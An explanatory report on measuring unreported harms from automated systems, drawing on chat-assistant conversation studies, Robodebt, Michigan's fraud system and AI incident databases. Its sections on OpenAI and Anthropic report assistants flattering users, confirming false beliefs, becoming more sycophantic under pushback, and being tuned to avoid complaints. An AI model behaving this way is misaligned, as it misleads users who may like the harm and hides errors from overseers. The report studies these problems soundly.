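Providers can look for problems in conversations that nobody has reported. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates what percentage of users show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The last column converts these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed three weeks earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of another chat assistant, Claude, cites the same user count.

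| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For the first row, the calculation is 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000. Some users show more than one sign, so the total could be between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

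OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how much real traffic matched them. The announcement doesn't give a sample size or the detection error rates, and OpenAI expects the estimates to change as its methods improve. OpenAI also says that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will flag some harmless ones. Because nearly all users are well, even a tiny error rate can inflate the estimates substantially. If the system wrongly flagged just 0.05% of healthy users for psychosis or mania, that would be about 400,000 people, or most of the 560,000.

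A more basic objection is that signs of distress are not evidence that ChatGPT caused harm. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some who mention them to ChatGPT may get useful help. In the complaint formula, OpenAI's figure is an estimate of exposure, the number of people a bad reply could have harmed. The number harmed depends on how ChatGPT answered them.

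OpenAI did examine the answers, and estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real traffic. But it did not publish the share that fell short before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many remained. On a separate set of difficult mental-health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tended to fail on them, so the 27% and 92% figures do not describe ordinary use.

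### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm, because they classified the assistant's behaviour as well as the user's state. They studied Claude, made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They examined a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

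A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For beliefs, "mild" could mean letting a wrong statistic pass, and "severe" could mean confirming a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

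| What the classifier looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the first three measures, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users often asked for the responses they received, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back.

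The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they appeared to have taken an action at odds with their own values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because the classifier assessed each conversation separately. A user who regretted the message a week later would be counted only if she said so in the same chat.

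To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations from Anthropic's user-feedback data. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, but this is partly true by definition, because the classifier identified those cases largely by users' expressions of regret.

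People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply. But ratings would probably be lower if users generally disliked these exchanges. A provider that used thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to inspect would tend to miss those in which users had come to believe something false.

If users do not recognise a harm, training can carry it into the next model. Companies often score replies with a preference model, which learns from examples to predict which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude and generated 32 replies to each. When a preference model picked the best reply to each prompt, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. This preference model had learned to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so it did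 not reward disempowerment the way raw ratings might, but it did little to discourage it.

### Flattery in personal advice

A newer study shows how a provider can use a random sample of conversations to look for sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and identified roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the advice conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

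Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back. Pushing back is a kind of complaint made directly to the assistant, and here it often made the advice worse. A user who objected to a fair assessment of her partner might get a less accurate one that agreed with her, and leave satisfied.

Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for its next models. In a test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic does not claim that the scenarios caused the improvement. The test conversations came from people who had used the feedback button, so they may not represent the conversations of people who never use it. Still, the random sample revealed a fault that satisfied users had little reason to report, and any resulting fix would benefit them too.

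### Errors and outside checks

The rates for severe cases depend heavily on how often the classifier raises false alarms. In the disempowerment study, it flagged severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, or about 1%, so a false-alarm rate of about 1% could account for all of them. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human labels on 50 conversations, and it came within one severity level 96% of the time. But a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have about a 60% chance of rating 50 harmless conversations without a single false alarm, so the check was far too small to rule out such a rate. Correcting the rates for severe cases would take a much larger hand-checked sample.

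The screening probably missed some problems too. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe. The broad pattern of far more problems in personal conversations than in technical ones is more reliable than any single rate, because random errors would be unlikely to produce such a large difference.

Outsiders cannot repeat either company's analysis, because only the provider has the conversations. The provider also chooses the definitions and decides what to publish. Anthropic's researchers released their classification prompts, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own users, but a regulator or university would still need access to the data. Both companies published some unflattering results, which counts slightly in their favour, but they may have withheld others.

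Laboratory tests are an imperfect substitute for user reports. *DelusionEval* fed real conversation histories back into GPT-4o and found substantially fewer behaviours linked to delusions than in the original transcripts, even though some version of GPT-4o had produced most of those conversations. The paper concludes that its test may underestimate the problem in some real settings.

### The privacy cost

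People tell chat assistants things they would not tell a colleague, and few would want the provider's employees to read them. Anthropic's studies try to avoid this by analysing conversations in aggregate. In the disempowerment study, which used a tool called Clio, one model classified each conversation and briefly described the relevant behaviour. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length. Researchers saw the summaries and counts, but not the conversations.

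Studying summaries instead of reading the conversations protects users but makes the findings somewhat less accurate. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the summaries did not always match the conversations, and researchers who cannot read the conversations have few ways to catch such mistakes. They can check conversations that users have agreed to share, as Anthropic did for a small subset in its study of personal advice. But these come from users who clicked a feedback button, so a classifier that works well on them may work less well on other users' conversations.

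Aggregated analysis can also lead to a better model, but it doesn't directly help the person in the conversation, because nobody goes back to tell them that the advice was wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that acts on individual cases. When a user shows signs of suicide risk or of intent to harm others, a model may write a short "safety summary", which ChatGPT can use to respond more carefully in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

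A record of who is vulnerable can be dangerous. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs, acknowledges that similar methods could help someone profile vulnerable users or exploit them at a weak moment. The paper recommends that any safety system based on its methods include human review and a way to contest decisions. Wrongly flagged users could contest a decision only if the provider told them about the flag.

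## What a complaint corrects and what it leaves in place

When a complaint reaches the right office, staff usually look only at the complainant's own case. They first reject complaints outside their remit and move urgent ones to the front of the queue. A reviewer then reopens the decision, examines the evidence, and confirms or changes the outcome. If the reviewer changes it, the complainant gets the benefit or a refund, and the office closes the file.

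This is case correction, whereas system correction means removing the fault that caused the error, then finding and repairing the earlier decisions it affected. Complaint procedures often omit this step. Colorado's new act, for example, requires a company to review only the cases of people who ask.

The two kinds of correction differ greatly in how many people they help. Suppose a fault harms 200 people, each with a 2% chance of complaining. Case correction will repair about four of the 200 decisions. But the chance that at least one person complains is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so an office that searched for similar cases after its first upheld complaint would nearly always have the chance to repair all 200. This assumes that people decide independently whether to complain and that the reviewer can tell a general fault from a one-off mistake. If nobody can see the harm, no first complaint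 arrives and the search never begins.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, continued even though people repeatedly won cases against it. The automated scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, and it used a simple calculation called income averaging rather than machine learning.

The law based a person's benefit on her income in each fortnight. Robodebt took her annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated any gap between this average and the income she had reported as a sign of overpayment. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the system bills her for money she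 was entitled to. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about this mistake in 2017.

The Department of Human Services had evidence of the problem before it started running the scheme. In 2014 its analysts found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. This figure comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the findings of the royal commission into Robodebt. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the law.

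People could dispute a debt by sending in payslips or bank statements, but the scheme covered income from as far back as 2010–11, and many would no longer have had these records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt arose and, for some periods, gave no contact number. Someone who found her payslips could replace the averaged figures with real ones, but only in her own case.

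Others went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which overturned a number of averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal, and the manager responsible for appeals later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. But the department kept using averaging for another 32 months.

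It could do so because losing a case did it very little harm. According to The Canberra Times, the decisions would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier. By not appealing, the Department of Human Services gave up one person's debt and avoided publicity that could have threatened all the other debts. The royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings. Its legal division also had no proper system for monitoring the legal issues the rulings raised.

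In early 2018 the department's new head asked about another critical ruling: "Did we make an error?" The chief lawyer said no, because the department had relied on the information it had at the time. That was a poor answer about a method the department was using on hundreds of thousands of people, though it might have been reasonable if a single payslip had gone missing.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, did look at the whole Robodebt system and published a report in April 2017. But the royal commission found that officials at Social Services had misled the Ombudsman, first by withholding the 2014 legal advice and then by falsely claiming that the scheme had changed to deal with the concerns in it. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report to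 defend the scheme. An overseer who investigates a whole system therefore needs the power to get documents and some way to check that they are complete.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to an outline of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. This helped people whether or not they had objected. The personal finance site nestegg reports that the government refunded A$751 million and dropped claims for about another A$1 billion, benefiting about 430,000 people. Refunds began in July 2020, so someone who had paid a false debt in 2016 waited about four years.

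The New Daily (2023) gives 433,000 victims, 381,000 of whom had paid money they did not owe, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

The royal commission recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, which would help correct individual cases. To correct the system itself, it proposed a body to monitor and audit these decisions, a way to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, and the publication of significant first-tier rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

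### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify benefit fraud, and in many cases no human reviewed the system's decisions. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their benefits, had wages and tax refunds seized, or lost their homes.

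The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and finished reviewing the old ones two years later. The table's figures come from the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), with the numbers of reversals calculated from its percentages.

| Fraud findings nobody appealed | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
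| Decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. One reason was that many people did not find out in time. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. If that rate held for all 4,955 cases, appeals overturned about 4,600 findings, roughly one for every ten that the later review reversed. The high overturn rate was a much better warning of errors in unappealed cases here than in Medicare Advantage, where most unappealed denials appear to have been correct.

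The 93% error rate often reported for MiDAS comes from the first batch of reviews. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. In a later batch of 14,454 cases, it reversed only 47.5%, according to the State of Michigan (2017). The agency did not pick either batch at random, so neither rate describes the whole system. The 70% figure is better because it covers every unappealed case.

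A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It reversed other findings for lack of evidence. Like Robodebt, the agency had averaged income, spreading an employer's quarterly wage figure over the quarter. Income averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the later batch. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some people who had committed fraud may therefore have had their findings reversed.

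The review led to about $20.8 million in refunds. Lawsuits also helped people who had not appealed. One settlement would entitle more than 35,000 people to reversals, according to an estimate reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A separate class action, *Bauserman*, sought compensation for the damage the accusations caused and ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024.

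Even that settlement left out most of the accused. A press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database puts the list of claimants at about 8,100, compared with about 40,000 people accused, while Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. The settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had first seized on or after 9 March 2015. An innocent person could therefore win a reversal and still get nothing for a lost home because the state had taken her money earlier.

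### Avoiding complaints instead of errors

Robodebt continued partly because complaints had too few consequences for the department. But increasing the consequences for officials can lead to a different kind of mistake. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argues that officials who fear complaints learn to avoid complaints, not necessarily errors. People complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit but not when they are wrongly given one, so an unsure official can protect herself by approving the claim.

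Prendergast makes this precise with a model. An official has concluded that an applicant does not qualify, and the official is right with probability *q*. She suffers a penalty if her managers investigate and find that her decision was wrong.

If she refuses the application, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. In that case the applicant complains, and her managers investigate with probability *c*. If she approves it against her own judgement, she is wrong with probability *q*, but nobody complains. Her managers discover the mistake only if they check approvals on their own initiative, which they do with probability *m*. Refusing is at least as safe for her as approving only if

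(1 − *q*) × *c* ≤ *q* × *m*

If her judgement is right 90% of the time and her managers investigate every complaint, they must also check at least 11% of approvals (0.1 ÷ 0.9). If she is right only 60% of the time, they must check 67%. If they never check approvals, investigating even a small share of complaints makes it safer for her to approve everyone.

Managers can restore honest decisions by checking more approvals, ignoring some complaints, or both. In Prendergast's main example, the cost of checking rises with the square of the share checked. The best policy for an official who is right 90% of the time is to investigate about 99% of complaints and 11% of approvals. For one who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 79% and 53%. Managers should thus ignore a larger share of valid complaints about the less competent official, because she has more to fear from them and is more tempted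 to approve everybody. They end up investigating more cases and correcting fewer errors than they would if officials were honest without these measures.

Prendergast also cites evidence from Los Angeles, where the police department began in 1998 to investigate all complaints more seriously and to punish more officers. Complaints rose sharply, and the department suspended or fired more than 10% of its officers over the next few years. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. The drop fits the theory, since a suspect whom an officer leaves alone has no reason to complain. But a before-and-after comparison of one department cannot rule out other causes.

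The argument holds only if applicants want the benefit whether or not they qualify, officials fear investigation, and wrong approvals are hard to spot without one. The people who lose from a wrong approval must also be unaware of it or too disorganised to object. Taxpayers rarely know that a particular person received unemployment benefits by mistake, but the victim of a crime may well complain that the police failed to arrest somebody. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, concludes that customer feedback improves decisions where customers and managers want the same thing, as in most shops.

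Robodebt lacked one of these conditions. The officials responsible were under strong pressure to save money and had little to fear from complaints, so they did not become too generous. An overseer therefore needs to know what officials are rewarded for before deciding which errors to look for.

A company that tunes an automated system to reduce complaints is in much the same position as Prendergast's official. It could reduce them by making the system more accurate, or by approving doubtful applications from people who seem likely to object. A borrower who gets a loan she cannot afford will not complain when she receives it. Similarly, a chat assistant can avoid a thumbs-down by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

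If some groups complain less than others, the company can also reduce complaints by moving errors onto those groups. Prendergast's model leaves out this option because he assumes that everybody who is wrongly refused complains. The table shows how this could happen in the hypothetical agency from the first section, where 15% of harmed people complained in group A and 2% in group B.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
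|---|---|---|
| People harmed in group A | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed in group B | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Total harmed | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Complaints | 380 | 270 |

Complaints fall by 29% while harm rises by 17%. An engineer who tests several versions of the software and keeps the one with the fewest complaints could cause this without knowing that the groups exist. A safer target is the error rate in a random sample that includes both approvals and refusals. The company could still use complaints to find faults, as long as it did not reward anyone for reducing the number of complaints.

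### Remedies that do not depend on filing

One modest remedy is to have a single complaint trigger a second review, as Medicare Advantage does by automatically sending denials upheld on appeal to an independent reviewer. Patients with marketplace plans have to request that review themselves. KFF's figures imply that marketplace insurers upheld about 174,000 denials on appeal in 2024, and only about 3% of these are known to have gone to external review, though many of the others would not have qualified for it.

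Automatic forwarding spares patients a second appeal, but they still have to file the first. In 2024, only about 91,000 Medicare Advantage denials, or 2%, were appealed and fully upheld. Forwarding every denial would therefore give the independent reviewers about 45 times as many cases, and most of those denials would probably be correct. Reviewing a random sample would cost far less, though it would directly help only the patients whose cases were included.

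Searching past decisions after a confirmed fault can help many more people. The organisation has to describe the fault precisely, find every decision it could have affected, work out the right outcome for each, and contact the people concerned. These steps are often easier with software than with human officials, because software applies the same rule to everyone. The Medicare Advantage insurer that found a wrong taxpayer number in one file could identify 163 other payment requests that might have the same problem. But the organisation must have kept the data and software version behind each decision. With a machine-learning system, it may also be hard to identify the fault, and therefore the other cases that share it.

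Michigan and Australia repaired old decisions in different ways. Michigan re-examined its cases individually, which kept some justified fraud findings in place but took until 2017 and depended on records that employers were reluctant to provide. Australia cancelled every averaged debt, which spared people from having to find old payslips, but some of them probably did owe money, and taxpayers bore the loss. Cancelling everything makes most sense when a large share of the decisions are wrong and checking each one is expensive. If only 2% were wrong, individual checks would usually be better. Cancellation also seems fairer when the government had no lawful basis for the decisions.

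Courts can also provide a remedy for people who have not filed anything. In an opt-out group action, a few people sue on behalf of everybody who fits a description, and the result covers everyone who does not opt out. In an opt-in action, each person has to join, so many of the obstacles that stop people from complaining apply again. The Robodebt action was opt-out. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) names six applicants, but the settlement it approved provided A$112 million for about 380,000 people. The settlement also stopped the government from pursuing invalid debts against certain members of the group, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

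The main objection to opt-out actions is that they can settle the claims of people who have never heard of the case, and for little money. The A$112 million Robodebt settlement came to less than A$300 each before legal costs. Williams, McEwan and Carter (2021) point out in *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* that almost a third of the group received no payment. An opt-in action binds only people who consent, but those who do not join get nothing from it.

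The court set aside the first Robodebt settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and Beach (2026) approved a larger one on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The new settlement adds A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Lawyers Weekly lists another A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs, together 13% of the new money.

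The 125,000 are fewer than a third of the 430,000 people who benefited from the earlier refunds and cancelled debts. Some of the others may not have been eligible, so the gap does not measure how many missed out because they did not register. The government could calculate refunds from its own records, but it has no record of who went hungry or became ill because of a false debt. It is hard to compensate people accurately for such harm without asking them to come forward.

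Even so, an organisation that knows whom it has harmed can at least contact them. In October 2026 the Australian government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation because it had unlawfully suspended their welfare payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Those people no longer have to discover the error or find the right office, but they still have to apply.

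## What AI incident databases record and what they miss

Unlike a complaint office, a public AI incident database can record a harm that the victim never reported, because a journalist, researcher or lawyer can bring it to light instead. But someone has to publish an account of the harm first, which rarely happens. The databases are therefore good evidence that a type of harm occurs, but not of how common it is or who suffers it most.

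### How the three main databases collect entries

Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in reports, mostly news articles. Human editors decide whether each report describes an incident and group reports about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also use keyword alerts or translation software.

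The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses language models to sort news coverage into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. A news platform supplies the articles in clusters, each covering the same event. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so if a court case brings an old event back into the news, the new articles may become a separate entry.

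The third database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository, or AIAAIC. Like the AI Incident Database, it accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication.

The table compares the three. The definitions come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The figure for AIAAIC is the number of its entries in a dataset from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from Mengesha and colleagues.

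| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Submissions, mostly news articles | Clusters of news articles | Submissions and public reports |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Harm that AI has led to, directly or indirectly | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm |
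| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,478 entries |

Some incidents appear in more than one of the three databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the databases in September 2026, removed duplicates and screened out OECD entries in which AI had caused no actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016.

A small group of people supplies most of the AI Incident Database. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four people had submitted about half of the published incidents by May 2024. These contributors' reading and interests can shape which incidents are recorded. For example, seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system US police use to locate gunfire. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,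 Benn and Zilka, 2025) suggests that the focus on police technology may be partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports.

The sources are also mostly English-language media. In May 2024, 424 of AIAAIC's 905 entries (46.9%) concerned the United States alone, while 21 concerned India, which has about four times as many people. Americans probably encountered more AI systems, which would explain some of the gap, but its size probably also reflects which countries' news the contributors follow.

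### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. The table applies these filters to two cases based on their examples, with some details added for illustration. In one, a chatbot sends a shocking message to a user in the United States. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to everyone from certain postcodes.

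| Filter | Shocking chatbot message | Biased credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: somebody can notice the harm | The user reads the message | Each applicant sees only her own refusal |
| Attribution: people recognise an AI failure | The chatbot plainly wrote it | Applicants blame their income |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The user takes a screenshot | Nobody compares results by postcode before the lender replaces the model |
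| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The screenshot goes viral | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears about it |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | US newspapers cover the story | Contributors may miss an article in the local language |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | It describes a single event | The harm builds up over years |

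The chatbot is far more likely to appear in a database than the credit model, even though the credit model may have harmed thousands of people and the chatbot only one. Each filter removes a share of the cases that passed the one before, as does each step towards a complaint.

A database's definition of an incident can exclude a harm even after somebody has documented it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate slowly are unlikely to appear. AIAAIC also requires the event to become public, so its definition excludes any harm that nobody hears about.

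### Missing victims

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and sorted the victims into overlapping groups. Members of the public going about ordinary life were harmed in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35%, and people vulnerable through factors such as age or poverty in 34%.

Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They found that most harmed people or companies that had not used the system, such as women whose faces appeared in fake pornography and companies defrauded with a cloned voice. Deliberate misuse was the most common cause.

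Generative AI may do more harm to its users than incident databases show. Li and colleagues note that harms such as psychological addiction, isolation and declining critical thinking may fall largely on users, and these harms have no single event to report. People may also like the conversations that harm them, as the studies of chat assistants found. Someone who discovers a fake nude image of herself knows she has been wronged and can show a journalist the evidence, but a user who has gradually stopped confiding in her friends may not connect this with the assistant she talks to instead.

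*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 1,331 incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The study labelled each incident with at most one main harm to an individual child. That harm was sexualisation in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in 131, together about a third of the total. It was addiction or compulsive use in 79.

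Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking does not show that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependence or subtle persuasion, because those harms develop in private and rarely produce an event anyone could report. In one of their cases, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates and shared them in chat groups. Identifiable victims, images and a named school make a case like this easier for reporters to write about. Because the researchers relied on public reports and did not interview children, they could not find harms that families had kept to themselves or never noticed.

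### Missing firms

The databases concentrate on famous companies. Large technology firms built or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. A recruitment agency or landlord that buys software from a little-known supplier is less likely to attract a reporter, even if its software makes the same mistakes.

Companies add very little to these databases. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, but only five were official, proactive responses. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, politicians and other outsiders, or statements that journalists had requested.

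Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies disclose more to their investors. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted incidents and disclosed risks into 24 types, then checked whether each firm had disclosed a risk of the same type before or after the incident. They could do this for 1,901 incidents.

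In half of the cases, the firm did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. These figures overstate disclosure, because a general warning about inaccurate AI counts. The firms themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

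In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already included in its filings. The filings contained nothing comparable to another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The Turkish case probably reached a database because the victims could measure their lost traffic and publish the story themselves. A small shop that slipped down the search results would find it much harder to get attention.

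This study measures which incidents in the databases are missing from company filings, so it cannot reveal harms that are missing from both. Its sample also shows how narrow the databases' record is, with five firms (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounting for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. Of the full set of 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no SEC-registered firm, so company filings offer no check on them. When Allmendinger and colleagues did their study, these included incidents at OpenAI, which had more than any registered firm except Alphabet.

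### What an incident count measures

The formula for complaints also works for databases if the filing rate becomes a recording rate, the share of harms that end up in the database:

recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × recording rate

A rise in recorded harms could therefore mean that more people are using AI, that AI is causing more harm per use, or that the press is paying more attention. Entry counts also don't measure how many people were harmed, because one entry can cover any number of victims. Michigan's false fraud findings affected tens of thousands of people, while many of the 41 Tesla crashes that Richards and colleagues identified involved only a few.

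Mengesha and colleagues ran into all of these problems when they tried to estimate how many conversations each year involved a US user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They searched two databases for matching entries, using a language model and some human checks, then made a separate estimate from survey and company data.

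| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Individual harms left after removing duplicates and general stories, OECD monitor | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
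| Estimated conversations in which users sought support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The large increase in the second row comes almost entirely from two of the 12 entries, neither of which describes a single incident. One reports OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and the other describes a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Of the other ten entries, six describe individual cases, three report safety tests, and one covers a warning from the American Psychological Association. If OpenAI had published its estimate a few months later, in 2026, most of the increase might have appeared in that year instead.

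The OECD monitor can list the same case many times. Its 77 matching entries for 2025 covered only three separate cases, with four harms, because news outlets kept reporting on the same few deaths and lawsuits.

The estimates in the last two rows suggest that chatbots became safer per conversation. The estimated share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% in 2024 (2.4 million out of 4 million) to 33% in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues have medium confidence in this conclusion, and their statistical model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

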